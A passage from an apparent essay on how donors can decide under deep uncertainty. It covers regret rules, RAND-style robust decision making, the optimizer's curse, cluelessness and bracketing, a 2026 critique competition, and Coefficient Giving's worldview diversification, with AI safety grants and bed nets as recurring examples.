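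Regret is the gap between a strategy's result and the best result available in the same scenario. With receptive governments, A would have yielded 10, so B's regret is 6 and C's is 4. C has the smallest maximum regret in the table, so it is the choice under minimax regret, a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage described. The rule assumes that the donor should judge a result against what was achievable at the time. It handles extinction better than maximin does, because a scenario in which everyone dies whatever the donor chooses adds no regret to any strategy.

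Lempert and colleagues report that Savage saw minimax regret as a rule of thumb for people who are vague about probabilities, to be used only when some strategy keeps the largest loss acceptably small. He also warned that it can be too sensitive to unlikely events with huge consequences. For example, if A yields 1,000 when governments are receptive, minimax regret favours A even if the chance of that is one in a million and the campaign will almost certainly do nothing or cause harm.

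Adding an option that the donor would not choose can also change the answer. Suppose strategy D, private screening of DNA orders, yields 10 if governments are indifferent and nothing otherwise. C's largest regret rises from 4 to 7, while B's stays at 6, so the donor switches from C to B. Even without D, the donor would choose B if regret were measured as a share of the best possible result, since B falls short by at most 60% and C by up to 67%. Lempert and colleagues offer both measures, arguing that losing $100 matters more to someone who could have made $200 than to someone who could have made $1 million.

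Before giving up on probabilities, the donor should check how much the estimates can vary without changing which option is best. If indifferent and hostile governments stay equally likely, the campaign (A) has the highest expected value whenever the chance of receptive governments is above 3 in 7, or about 43%. Two donors who put that chance at 50% and 80% can both back the campaign without settling their disagreement. Donors who put it at 20% and 80% would need to resolve their disagreement about that chance first.

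### Robust decision making

The RAND method, robust decision making, starts from proposed actions instead of a forecast. A strategy is robust if it does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures and by the standards of people with different values.

To apply this method to the respirator stockpile, the donor might specify a few strategies, the measures of success, the uncertainties outside anyone's control, and a computer model that links them. The uncertainties might be how fast the pathogen spreads, how long the outbreak lasts, how many crew members come to work, and how long chlorine deliveries continue. Ten values of each give 10,000 possible futures, and testing three strategies in all of them takes 30,000 runs. At this stage, nobody has to estimate how likely each future is.

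Analysts then look for what the failures have in common. Perhaps the stockpile fails in nearly every future where the outbreak outlasts the filters. This is much more useful than an average score because the donor can act on it, for example by buying washable filters or reserving factory capacity. The analysts test the revised plan against the same futures, and the donor revises it again to address any new weaknesses.

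When a weakness is too expensive to fix in advance, the donor sets signposts, which are observations that would trigger a planned change of course. For example, if too many workers skip a mask drill, the donor might move money to equipment that lets fewer people run the plant. The donor can also take hedging actions, which limit the damage if an assumption fails, and shaping actions, which make that failure less likely.

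Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on sustainable development in the twenty-first century. They found no fixed near-term strategy that was robust, so they developed an adaptive one, "Safety Valve", and tested it against the futures where it did worst. They consider probabilities more useful late in such an analysis, when only a few important uncertainties remain and people can ask how likely the bad futures would have to be to justify a different strategy.

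### From California to AI

The closest real application to catastrophic risk is *Reopening California* (Nascimento de Lima, Lempert and colleagues, 2021), which tested 78 rules for tightening and relaxing the state's COVID-19 restrictions. Some rules kept the same case thresholds throughout, some loosened them on a set date, and others loosened them as vaccination spread. The simulations varied factors unknown at the time, including how many people would accept vaccines, how well vaccines would stop transmission, and how people would behave afterwards.

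Fixed thresholds sometimes did worse than thresholds that were relaxed over time, on both deaths and days of restrictions. A fixed baseline rule, about as cautious as California's actual plan, had a regret of 12 deaths per 100,000 people and 238 days of restrictions. Starting four times as cautious and halving the caution in March 2021 reduced the regret to 4 deaths and 229 days. Starting equally strict but cutting the caution by nine tenths in July gave 9 deaths and 213 days. Because both alternatives beat the baseline on both measures, one has to decide how many days of open schools are worth a life only when choosing between the first, which has fewer deaths, and the second, which has fewer days of restrictions.

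This is good evidence that the method can find improvements that officials miss, at least within a model. The study appeared in October 2021, too late to help with these decisions, because both alternatives would have relaxed the rules before then. The team could also calibrate its model against nine months of Californian deaths, whereas nobody has comparable data for an existential catastrophe.

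Exploratory modeling has been proposed for AI but apparently not fully applied. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* (2026) reports having seen no computational work of this kind in AI governance, and suggests building a model to test think tanks' plans against tens of thousands of futures. One set of futures might begin with a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, where companies make many of the most advanced chips. A plan's success could then depend on whether the factories survive, whether the United States has stockpiled chips, and whether the Dutch government restricts exports of chipmaking machines.

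Signposts would be especially hard to design for AI. When companies and governments hide their progress, the warning may come only when it is already time to act, so a think tank would need to prepare for many situations that never arise. If think tanks all test their plans on the same model, they are also more likely to miss the same things. They now make different mistakes, so some may happen to be ready for a shock that surprises the others.

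Policy researchers also aim for robustness, but in a looser sense. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should prioritise avoiding disaster on the way to artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), whatever course the technology takes, and keep its long-term options open. They present this as an alternative to trying to win the race or slow it down. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) similarly calls for public-sector rules that hold up under several different paths of AI progress. These aims are sensible, but a claim of robustness is worth more the harder someone has looked for futures in which the strategy fails.

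### Probabilities by the back door

A common objection is that robust methods only hide the probabilities in the choice of scenarios. Lempert and colleagues count a future as plausible if no available information refutes it, but somebody has to decide what to leave out. One example they give of useful information is that economic growth is unlikely to average more than 4% a year over the century. That judgement is a statement about probability, and people who expect AI to transform the economy would reject it.

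Counting scenarios has the same problem. Suppose the donor calls a strategy adequate if it comes within 2 units of the best one. In the original table, B and C are adequate in two of the three scenarios, and A in only one. If an analyst splits "receptive" into eight versions that differ only in which country leads the treaty talks, A becomes adequate in eight of ten scenarios, and B and C in two, although nothing about the world has changed.

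Part of the answer is to include doubtful futures, because people can examine and discard an implausible scenario that drives the result only if someone has generated it. Analysts can also try many different sets of probabilities, as with the 43% threshold, to show which judgement matters. Both steps still require judgement, so robust decision making is most convincing as a way to find weaknesses in a plan and improve it. Choosing between two finished plans that fail in different futures still requires at least a rough view of which futures are more likely.

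Caution also lowers expected value. A donor who chooses B over A gives up 1.8 of 5.6 expected units, or about a third. That might be reasonable for a government responsible for everyone's safety. But Lempert and colleagues accept that robustness may not suit people such as entrepreneurs, for whom missing a rare opportunity counts as failure. A philanthropist who practises hits-based giving is in much the same position. A donor who provides 1% of a field's money also has less reason to be cautious with it, because other people's grants already spread the risk.

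### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

A donor who calculates expected values and funds the project with the highest one will tend to overestimate how much good it does, even if the estimates are right on average. Suppose ten projects would each do exactly 100 units of good, and an honest evaluator estimates each one with a standard error of 50. The highest estimate will be about 177 on average. With a hundred equally good projects, it will be about 225.

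The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. It can happen without bias, because the option at the top of a list is likely to be one whose estimate is too high by chance. The least reliable estimates can be too high by the most, so when a list mixes careful estimates with wild guesses, a wild guess will often rank first. Estimates of the cost of reducing existential risk, which can span a factor of several hundred for a single field, are about as prone to this as any.

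The usual correction is to combine each estimate with a prior, a judgement about how good such projects tend to be before seeing the estimate. If the prior is centred on zero, and both the prior and the errors follow a bell curve, the corrected value is:

estimate × (prior spread)² ÷ [(prior spread)² + (error)²]

If the prior has a spread of 10, an estimate of 1,000 with an error of 100 shrinks to 1,000 × 100 ÷ (100 + 10,000), or about 10. An estimate of 20 with an error of 5 shrinks only to 20 × 100 ÷ (100 + 25) = 16. The first project looked fifty times better before the adjustment but is the worse choice after it.

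Karnofsky made this argument on GiveWell's blog in 2011, in a post against taking expected-value estimates literally even when they are unbiased. He worried about donors who calculate that a charity with a slim chance of doing enormous good must beat everything else. When the error grows with the claim, a bigger claim can deserve less weight. With the same prior and an error of a tenth of the estimate, an estimate of 100 shrinks to 50, 1,000 to 10, and 10,000 to 1.

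The correction depends heavily on the prior, though. With a prior spread of 100, the estimate of 1,000 shrinks only to 500, while the estimate of 20 hardly changes. The two projects switch rank once the spread passes about 13, and a funder probably couldn't say with confidence whether the right spread is 10 or 15.

A bell-curve prior is questionable too. With a spread of 10, it makes a project worth even 100 units practically impossible, so an evaluator who gets an estimate of 1,000 with an error of 100 should doubt the prior as well as the estimate. In global health, the best interventions were around 60 times as cost-effective as the median one, which suggests that exceptional projects are much more common than a bell curve would allow. A prior that reflected this would shrink high estimates less.

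A funder could learn how much to shrink its estimates by comparing early estimates with later findings. This should work fairly well for health grants, but for existential risk it would only correct the estimates for the early links in a theory of change. Much of the estimated value comes from the number of people at stake, and we may learn very little about that from the record of ordinary charities. Shrinking an estimate towards zero also doesn't change its sign, so it can't help a donor who doesn't know whether an action's total effects are good or bad.

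People might reasonably turn down tiny chances of vast payoffs even if they trusted the probabilities. Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes rejecting an option only when another one "stochastically dominates" it, meaning that the other gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. Alone, this rule rarely decides between a risky option and a safe one, because usually neither dominates the other. But a donor is also very unsure how much value the world will contain regardless of the grant, and Tarsney shows that adding enough of this background uncertainty can make the option with the higher expected value dominant.

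That is much harder when the option's advantage rests on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff, so the donor may decline a gamble with, say, a 10⁻³⁰ chance of success. Whether a one-in-a-million project is also optional depends on how wide the background uncertainty is. The theory assumes precise probabilities, so a donor who has no idea what the chance is can't apply it.

### One chain or many perspectives

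In 2014 Karnofsky broadened his argument into a contrast between two styles of reasoning. In sequence thinking, a person breaks a decision into steps, makes a best guess at each, and accepts whatever conclusion follows. In cluster thinking, the person looks at the decision from several perspectives and weighs the conclusion from each by how much they trust that perspective.

Suppose a calculation makes an AI project look 1,000 times as good as bed nets. A donor considering the project also knows that several experts doubt the method, that the team has never finished a project, that similar work has achieved little, and that other funders with the same values have turned it down. A sequence thinker could halve the estimate for each of these four worries and still conclude that the project is more than 60 times as good as bed nets. A cluster thinker would probably decline, because they treat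 the calculation as only one perspective and don't give it more weight for producing an enormous number.

Karnofsky preferred clusters for final decisions mainly because he thought people leave important things out of their chains of reasoning, and that an extreme conclusion is often a sign that they have. Lempert and colleagues offer some support from other fields, noting that in weather prediction and machine learning, averaging several models is frequently more accurate than using any one of them. But averaging works best when the models make different mistakes, so five perspectives from people who read the same essays and attend the same conferences may add little more than one would.

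He still valued sequence thinking for generating ideas and for discussion, since it makes assumptions explicit. Cluster thinking makes that harder, because people rarely write down how much weight they give each perspective, and a grantmaker who dislikes a project can always find another perspective that counts against it. Cluster thinking also favours conventional opinion. In the early 2000s, a cluster thinker would probably have refused to fund work on AI safety, because few experts took the danger seriously, nobody had a track record in the field, and the case for it rested almost entirely on one long chain of argument.

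## What if nobody can tell whether an action helps or harms in the long run?

Suppose a donor is considering giving $1 million to an AI safety research group. The group might make advanced systems safer, or its best people might leave to build more dangerous ones. If the donor has reasons to expect both and no idea how to weigh them, philosophers would call the donor clueless, meaning that the donor has no justified view on whether the grant would have better or worse long-run effects overall than the alternative.

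### Unknown effects that cancel and reasons that don't

*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) starts with someone who helps an old woman across the road. This delays both of them by a few seconds, which then delays everyone they meet and eventually changes which children are conceived. One of those children's descendants might be a murderous dictator. The unforeseen effects of the good deed are almost certainly larger than its immediate benefit, and nobody knows whether they are good overall.

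These effects won't actually cancel. If an act has 10,000 independent effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad, the net result will on average be about 80 times the size of one effect. Greaves argues that they cancel *in expectation*. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past her does. Since we should give both stories the same probability, they add nothing to the difference in expected value between helping and walking past. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless.

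The argument relies on a principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when the evidence favours none of them. The philosopher James Lenman rejected such reasoning, and the principle contradicts itself if applied everywhere. Someone who knows only that a book's cover is a single colour would give red a probability of one half if the options are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if the options are ten colours. Greaves replies that the principle can fail for book covers and still hold for exact mirror-image stories. That seems right, though *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her way of separating harmless cases from troubling ones fails.

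Complex cluelessness arises when there are specific reasons to expect one action to have better long-run effects than another, different reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is the Against Malaria Foundation. The usual cost-effectiveness estimates count the young children saved by its bed nets. But saving children also changes population size, and people disagree about whether a larger population is good. Outside funding for health might also reduce the pressure on governments to provide it themselves. The arguments about overpopulation and underpopulation aren't symmetrical, so the principle of indifference doesn't justify treating them as balanced.

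The AI safety grant has the same structure. Better research and faster development of dangerous systems are different mechanisms, with different evidence behind each.

### A range instead of a number

Suppose the $1 million grant might do anything from raising the chance of extinction by one in a million to lowering it by two in a million. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, its expected effect is between 8,000 lives lost and 16,000 saved.

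On the view that Greaves explores, each number in this range is an expected value that the evidence allows. The evidence doesn't favour one over the others, and more thought wouldn't reveal a true figure among them. Philosophers represent this with imprecise probabilities, a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. A common decision rule, called maximality, is to prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set. By that rule, the donor can't rank the grant above or below keeping the money.

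Taking the midpoint, which is 4,000 lives saved at $250 each, would mean giving the optimistic and pessimistic distributions equal weight, and the donor has no grounds for doing that.

Being unable to rank two options is also different from thinking them equally good. If the grant and keeping the money were equally good, adding a guaranteed 100 lives saved to the grant would make it the better option. Here, the addition only shifts the range to between 7,900 lives lost and 16,100 saved, so the donor still can't rank them. For the same reason, a little extra evidence in favour of an action often doesn't end cluelessness.

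Switching to bed nets doesn't avoid the problem. At $5,000 per life saved, $1 million saves 200 children. If the nets' side effects might raise or lower the chance of extinction by one in 10 million, the expected total is between 600 lives lost and 1,000 saved. Including future generations would make both ranges far wider.

### The unawareness argument

DiGiovanni (2026), a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues in *Cluelessness* that this predicament is universal. The piece summarizes a longer series and has the same title as Greaves's. His argument concerns impartial altruism, meaning concern for the total consequences for everyone, everywhere, at any time. It has three premises.

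Under the normative premise, a person has impartial grounds for preferring one action to another only if they expect, at least loosely, that an idealised version of themselves, able to work through every possible consequence, would give the first action the higher expected value. It isn't enough that the action seems good by some rule of thumb. The person doesn't have to know what their idealised self would conclude, but they need some overall reason to expect one answer over the other.

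The conceptual premise is that if we understand the consequences of our actions too coarsely, we have no reason to prefer one action to another. We then shouldn't assign the actions precise expected values or force ourselves to make a "best guess" about which is better.

According to the empirical premise, our understanding is that coarse for every pair of actions. Categories like "AI takes over" and "humanity survives" each cover futures that differ vastly in value. There are also possibilities that nobody has thought of. DiGiovanni points out that people who try to do the most good keep discovering considerations that turn an apparent benefit into a harm, so there are probably more to find. The possibilities people have thought of may also be a biased sample, since people are more likely to think of interesting ones.

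If all three premises hold, nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds. But honesty, compassion and loyalty can still guide people who have no idea how their actions will affect the universe as a whole.

The empirical premise is the hardest to defend because it covers *every* pair of actions. It is much easier to believe that donors can't rank most AI safety grants than that nobody can rank any two actions.

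### Why "robust" causes may not escape

Many people who accept that the far future is hard to predict look for work that seems good however that future turns out. DiGiovanni rejects six versions of this approach.

| Approach | Why it looks safe | DiGiovanni's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that the unknowns cancel | Nobody knows which way they point | Each discovery is evidence about what remains undiscovered, and it is unclear how to weigh that evidence |
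| Assume that the unknowns resemble the knowns | Known considerations are the only sample available | The sample is biased, and not knowing the direction of the bias doesn't make it zero |
| Copy what worked in the past | An altruist in 1800 would have done well to promote peace and careful thought | Success on Earth over two centuries may not carry over to superintelligent AI or space settlement |
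| Trust simple arguments | Fewer steps can go wrong | The many complicated effects may together outweigh the simple ones |
| Prevent permanent outcomes that could come soon | The event is close and its effects last | People can't compare such broadly described outcomes, or control which one they make more likely |
| Leave the problem to wiser successors | They will know more | Attempts to empower them have side effects that are just as hard to judge |

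Most existential-risk work depends on preventing permanent outcomes that could come soon, but preventing one can do harm if a worse one may take its place. Suppose a project lowers the probability of a takeover by an indifferent AI by 11 percentage points. Ten of those points go to a future run by benevolent people and one goes to a future run by a tyrant. If the benevolent future is 5 units better than the takeover and the tyranny is 2 units worse, the project's expected effect is 0.10 × 5 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.48 units. If the benevolent future is only 1 unit better and the tyranny is 20 units worse, the expected effect is 0.10 × 1 − 0.01 × 20 = −0.10 units. The project then does harm in expectation, even though it adds ten times as much probability to the good future as to the bad one.

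This is a good answer to anyone who says that reducing existential risk must be good on any view of the future. It also gives the funder something definite to argue about, because the project is harmful only if the tyranny is worse than the takeover by more than ten times as much as the benevolent future is better than it. Some people will be confident that the difference isn't that large, and they will then ask whether the ten-to-one ratio is right.

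The objection to leaving the problem to successors is less convincing when applied to simply saving money, because it then relies on possibilities such as other donors copying the example and missing an urgent opportunity. But DiGiovanni's argument requires only that nobody can say whether such harms outweigh the benefits, even if the harms are unlikely.

Comparing strategies across thousands of simulated futures doesn't solve the problem either, because people can only simulate futures they have thought of. Cluster thinking combines several perspectives and gives more weight to the ones a donor trusts more. But if even the most trustworthy perspective doesn't show which of two actions is better, adding less trustworthy ones may not help.

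### Setting aside what nobody can weigh

A natural response is to ignore the effects we are clueless about and decide based on the rest. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) turns this intuition into a decision rule called bracketing. The rule treats the ignored effects as giving no usable reason either way, without assuming that they cancel out.

In top-down bracketing, one of two versions, the donor looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom they can still say which option is better in total. If the same option is better for all of these groups, the donor should choose it.

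To apply this to a choice between the AI safety grant and $1 million of bed nets, begin with the children who would get the nets. For them, the nets are worth 200 lives and the grant makes almost no difference. Now add other people alive today. The grant changes each one's chance of dying by between one in a million worse and two in a million better. After about 100 million people have been added, the grant's best case reaches 200 lives, and the donor can no longer say that the nets are better for the group. The largest groups that still give an answer therefore contain all the children and just under 100 million others. All of them favour the nets, so the donor buys nets. (This leaves out the nets' own side effects on the people added.)

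In bottom-up bracketing, we consider each person separately and leave out everyone for whom we can't tell whether the action helps or harms. Only the children remain, so the nets are again the better choice.

Kollin and colleagues argue that for real donors bracketing favours near-term work over work aimed at the far future. The grant example shows that a donor who favours near-term work may still choose AI safety over global health. Suppose the donor is confident that the grant lowers the chance of AI killing everyone within twenty years by between 0.5 and 2 in a million. The expected benefit to people alive today is then 4,000 to 16,000 lives, far more than 200, so the donor can set aside all future generations and still choose the grant. This reasoning fails if the donor is clueless about the grant's effects on the next twenty years, but many people who work on AI safety would say that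 they aren't.

Bottom-up bracketing can favour an option that is worse overall in every possible state of the world. Both versions of bracketing can also rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, and someone might exploit that cycle to lead the donor through a series of losing trades. Kollin and colleagues reply that a natural extension of the rule to a series of choices prevents this.

### How should the effects be divided up?

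Bracketing gives different answers depending on what counts as a separate effect. The most obvious choice is to treat the effect on each person separately, since people are what altruists care about. But small changes determine who is born. If donating nets brings some future people into existence and prevents others from being born, it may be clearly good for the first group and clearly bad for the second. The donor then can't set those people aside one by one, and is clueless about whether the good outweighs the bad.

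Dividing effects by place and time works better in practice. A donor can say what bed nets will do in a Malawian village this decade but has no idea what they will do on a distant planet in 10,000 years, so the donor leaves the planet out of the decision. However, nobody cares about regions of space and time for their own sake.

Sometimes considering different groups leads to opposite conclusions. A campaign to reduce meat-eating helps farmed animals, but less farming could leave more room for wild animals, whose lives may contain more suffering than pleasure. If the donor can judge the effect on each group but not on both together, each is as large a group as the donor can assess. The donor would favour the campaign when considering only farmed animals and oppose it when considering only wild animals, so bracketing gives no guidance.

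In *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025), DiGiovanni extends the idea by setting aside whole moral views instead of effects. His example is kicking a puppy. An impartial altruist who is clueless about the far future can't say that this is wrong, because it might shock an onlooker into working harder on AI safety. But impartial altruism doesn't favor the kick either, so DiGiovanni sets it aside and relies on views such as "follow your conscience".

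This rules out obvious cruelty without requiring anyone to invent a probability, but it doesn't settle what counts as one view. Suppose an engineer finds a dangerous flaw and must choose between telling the press and reporting it internally. Whether both options are acceptable can depend on whether "virtue ethics" counts as a single view or as two, one putting honesty first and the other loyalty. DiGiovanni accepts that there is no obviously right way to decide. He thinks the rule plausibly supports near-term work, but a donor who gives some weight to a view that the stakes in the far future are enormous could easily disagree.

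### The 2026 competition

In June 2026, Tremlett and Aldred (*Announcing*, 2026) invited critiques of DiGiovanni's argument and offered up to $50,000 for a decisive one. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that 76 essays arrived and nobody won the large prize. The judges saw promise in the winners' approaches but hadn't significantly changed their minds. Their verdict is only weak evidence for the argument, since the judges were DiGiovanni himself, Clifton (who helped develop bracketing) and Andreas Mogensen (who wrote "Maximal Cluelessness").

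In his winning essay, Elliott Thornley grants imprecise probabilities but disputes the claim that they never justify a preference. For example, a donor might have to choose between funding a safety team at an AI company, a campaign to pause AI development, and a conference that brings both sides together. Under one set of probabilities, the team is worth 2 units and the campaign −1. Under another, the team is worth −1 and the campaign 2. The conference is worth 0 under both, so the donor can't rank it against either alternative. But tossing a coin to choose between the team and the campaign has an expected value of 0.5 under both sets of probabilities and any mixture of them, so it is better than funding the conference.

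If that is right, some preferences are justified after all. The essay then suggests choosing an option that is uniquely best under at least one of the allowed distributions. Clifton liked the argument but considered this very weak support, since the safety team could be best under one distribution and terrible under another. He also doubted whether donors could identify such options in practice, and whether they have to prefer the coin toss. Thornley's argument seems more useful for ruling out bad compromises than for choosing between the team and the campaign.

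Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objected that maximality is too sensitive to outliers. A single distribution under which an action does worse is enough to remove a firm preference for it, even if it does better under a thousand others. One of his alternatives measures the strength of the case for an action by dividing the distance between the ranges' midpoints by the sum of their half-widths. Comparing the AI grant with doing nothing gives 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.33. A score of 1 would mean that the ranges no longer overlapped.

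The score helps show that some cases of cluelessness are much closer to a clear answer than others. But as Clifton objected, nobody knows exactly where the ranges end. If the worst case for the grant is 2.5 in a million instead of 1 in a million, the score falls to about −0.11 and the advice reverses.

### Are best guesses good enough?

Other critics defend ordinary best guesses. Forecasters beat chance on hard geopolitical questions, even though they can't foresee everything that matters. Michael Dickens argues that if we trust such guesses when a situation is partly new, we can also have some confidence, though much less, in guesses about the far future.

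DiGiovanni agrees that the difference is one of degree. In everyday decisions, people understand the main mechanisms or have succeeded often in similar cases. They have neither advantage when judging an action's total consequences, so a slightly positive record in short-term forecasting has to be weighed against bias and against explicit models that give conflicting answers. He draws the line where the answer depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, Jim Buhler's shortlisted entry, objects that it is unclear where this line falls. That vagueness makes it harder to be sure that every impartial comparison lies beyond the line, though it doesn't show that cases far beyond it are fine.

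*Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026), another shortlisted entry, treats unawareness as a shortage of thinking time. People may know the relevant facts without having worked out what follows from them. Under this model, they can estimate how much unawareness remains and decide when to stop deliberating. The model fits a donor who has overlooked an implication of familiar facts better than one who lacks the concepts to describe what will matter.

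The pragmatic defence is that people who commit to precise guesses make better decisions. To show this, one can simulate an agent that faces 1,000 choices, gaining one unit for each correct guess and losing one for each mistake. If 55% of its guesses are right, it finishes 100 units ahead, while an agent that never bets finishes with nothing.

But whoever writes the simulation has to choose the 55%, and at 45% the guesser finishes 100 units behind. DiGiovanni similarly answers the pragmatic defence by arguing that calling one method better on average already assumes a particular mix of problems. The guesser would do better if it could learn from its mistakes, which is a strong reason to act on best guesses about whether a fellowship produces researchers or a mask fits. This gives less support to guesses about an action's total effects, because nobody will ever find out whether those were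 right.

A simpler reply is that donors have to choose something, since even keeping the money is a choice. DiGiovanni agrees but says that having to choose doesn't give donors an impartial reason for what they choose. A donor who picks AI safety because they see no better option should give that as their reason.

### Does the argument prove too much?

*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, an essay published too late for the competition, compares cluelessness to radical doubt about whether the past is any guide to the future. A sceptic of this kind can't be refuted on their own terms, but that isn't a good reason to share the doubt. The essay argues that we can reasonably expect starting a nuclear war to be bad overall, and that we should be more confident of this than that all of DiGiovanni's premises are true. Arithmetic favours this way of thinking, because someone who gives each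 of three independent premises an 80% chance should give all three together only about 51%.

A commenter replied that survivors of a nuclear war might be more peaceful and more careful with dangerous technology. If someone concluded from this that the war would be good in the long run, why trust the essay's judgement over theirs? Beliefs about jumping off cliffs are reliable because people who got them wrong died, but nothing similar has corrected beliefs about all the effects a war will ever have. DiGiovanni similarly argues that we don't directly perceive which action has better total consequences, so an intuition about the total is only as good as our understanding of the individual consequences. He can still oppose nuclear war for reasons other than its total consequences.

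Greaves had raised a related worry about her own account. Choosing a degree, having children and giving up caffeine all involve conflicting reasons with no agreed way to weigh them, yet most people make these decisions without feeling paralysed. Either donors should be equally relaxed about their grants, or conflicting reasons don't fully explain donors' discomfort. DiGiovanni can answer that people understand their own lives far better than they understand the distant future. This explains why someone can choose a degree for their own benefit, but on his view they are still clueless about which degree is better for the universe.

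The essay also proposes that actions with good visible effects are more likely than not to have good invisible ones. This principle sounds sensible for saving lives and helping people run their own affairs. But people also eat meat, and a commenter pointed out that humanity's visible effect on farmed animals is enormous and terrible. If this harm were included, the principle would weigh in favour of human extinction, so it can be only one consideration among several.

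A more technical objection comes from the philosopher Caspar Hare. Suppose you can't rank a ticket for a holiday in the Alps against one for a beach holiday, and an extra $20 wouldn't settle it. Each ticket is in a sealed bag, you don't know which is where, and one bag also contains $20. You should obviously take the bag with the money, even though you know you won't be able to rank the two once you look inside. So it can be rational to prefer an option that you wouldn't prefer if you knew more, which casts doubt on the normative premise. DiGiovanni replies that such examples don't show which action has better expected consequences. They are also closer to simple cluelessness than to complex cluelessness, because each ticket is equally likely to be in either bag, whereas the unknown effects of nets and AI research have no such symmetry.

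A donor who rejects the unawareness argument still needs to know which premise they reject, because the alternatives lead to different grants. Someone who thinks an action can be justified by the good effects we aren't clueless about will probably choose work whose benefits appear soon. Someone who thinks best guesses are always legitimate can fund existential-risk work, but should include strange considerations in those guesses as well as comfortable ones. Someone who accepts nearly all of the argument but thinks waiting avoids the problem should put the $1 million in the bank until they know more.

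## How should money be split when moral views disagree?

A donor can know fairly well what two grants would achieve and still be unable to choose between them, because the grants help different beings. Suppose one gets hens out of cages and the other buys bed nets. The first may be a much better buy if hens matter even a hundredth as much as people, but it is a waste of money if they don't matter at all. No experiment will settle how much hens matter. Someone with $1,000 can act on the view they find most convincing, but a foundation that gives away more than $1 billion a year has to decide whether to back one view or several, and how much money to put behind each.

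### Coefficient Giving's four worldviews

Coefficient Giving backs several. It calls this worldview diversification, where a worldview is a bundle of moral and empirical assumptions that yields its own ranking of causes. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* names four:

- Global Health and Wellbeing: measurable gains, good evidence and quick feedback, often for the world's poorest people.
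- Global Catastrophic Risk: preventing unlikely events that could do extraordinary harm or permanently limit humanity's potential.
- Scientific and Technological Progress: improvements in discovery and innovation that compound over time.
- Animal-Inclusive: concern for animals as well as people.

The differences are partly about facts and methods. Someone who cares only about people alive today could still hold the catastrophic-risk worldview if they think a disaster is likely enough.

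Coefficient concedes a serious case against dividing the money. With perfect information, a funder might find that one worldview offers far better opportunities than the rest, and should then fund only those. Investors diversify partly to avoid ruin, but a foundation doesn't go bankrupt if all its grants fail, so it can bet everything on its best guess.

Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification (2016)*, the original version of the policy, shows how large the gaps could be. GiveWell's top charity could then save a year of human life for about $100, while cage-free campaigns spared about 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gains two years that are 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 years of hen life. A donor who values a hen's year as much as a person's should think the campaigns 10,000 times as good as the charity. A donor who values a person's year 100 times as much as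 a hen's should still think the campaigns 100 times as good, and one who gives hens no weight should think them worthless. Hardly any plausible weight on hens makes the campaigns and the charity about equally good.

Coefficient's main answer today is that some moral views are incommensurable, meaning they can't be compared on a shared scale. People who count all suffering equally and people who see something distinctively bad in human suffering disagree about what kind of thing matters, so no neutral calculation can show that one side's grants do more good. Coefficient therefore generally divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview. It accepts that this fails to maximise impact by any single standard, and that many philosophers would dispute the premise. The argument is a decent reason not to choose between worldviews by calculation, but it doesn't establish how much money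 each should get.

The second argument is diminishing returns. Karnofsky guessed that in causes like farm animal welfare or AI risk, once the best opportunities had funding, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each of the others. An even split would do 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while putting everything into the best one would do 5 × 2 = 10. Concentrating the money does more good only when the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others, and Karnofsky accepts that the argument fails if the gap is several orders of magnitude. His own hen figures give gaps that large, so diminishing returns can justify the policy only if one also distrusts those ratios. Karnofsky did distrust them, and for the same reasons that led him to cluster thinking, he regarded the plausible worldviews as roughly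 similar in expected value.

Diversifying also has option value. Coefficient's views have shifted a lot over the past decade, and a funder with experienced staff in several causes can move money quickly when its views shift again. This is a good reason to keep a small team in each area, but a weaker reason to give each area a large budget.

In 2016, Karnofsky began with expected value and treated incommensurability as a complication. Coefficient Giving now calls the argument from moral pluralism and incommensurability the most compelling one, and its current account leaves out his "veil of ignorance" argument. In that argument, people with different values make an agreement before any of them knows who will be rich. They might agree that whoever ends up with most of the money will fund everyone's favourite causes up to the point of diminishing returns. On his figures, the rich person's own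 cause would do half as much good as it could have, while everyone else's causes would gain enormously.

The newer argument is harder to overturn because data can't settle a disagreement that has no common scale. Better data could have overturned the older one by showing that one worldview was a hundred times as good as another. Coefficient still leaves room to concentrate its funding if one worldview ever looks overwhelmingly better. It also says that smaller donors, or those with firm convictions, can sensibly stick to a single area.

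### Three ways to divide one budget

A donor who wants to respect several moral views still needs a rule for combining them, and the choice of rule can matter more than the views themselves. Suppose the donor is 60% confident in view A and 40% confident in view B. Under view A, spending the budget on a catastrophic-risk fund scores 100 and spending it on a health fund scores 1. Under view B, the scores are 0 and 10.

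One rule is to maximise the expected score. The catastrophic-risk fund scores 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60 and the health fund scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6, so the catastrophic-risk fund gets all the money. It would still get everything if the donor's credence in view A were only 10%. This calculation assumes that a point on A's scale is worth as much as a point on B's. If it were worth less than about a fifteenth as much, the health fund would get everything instead, and it is hard to see how anyone could find out the exchange rate. A view on which trillions of future lives are at stake will determine where the money goes at almost any exchange rate, even if the donor thinks the view is probably false, a problem philosophers call fanaticism.

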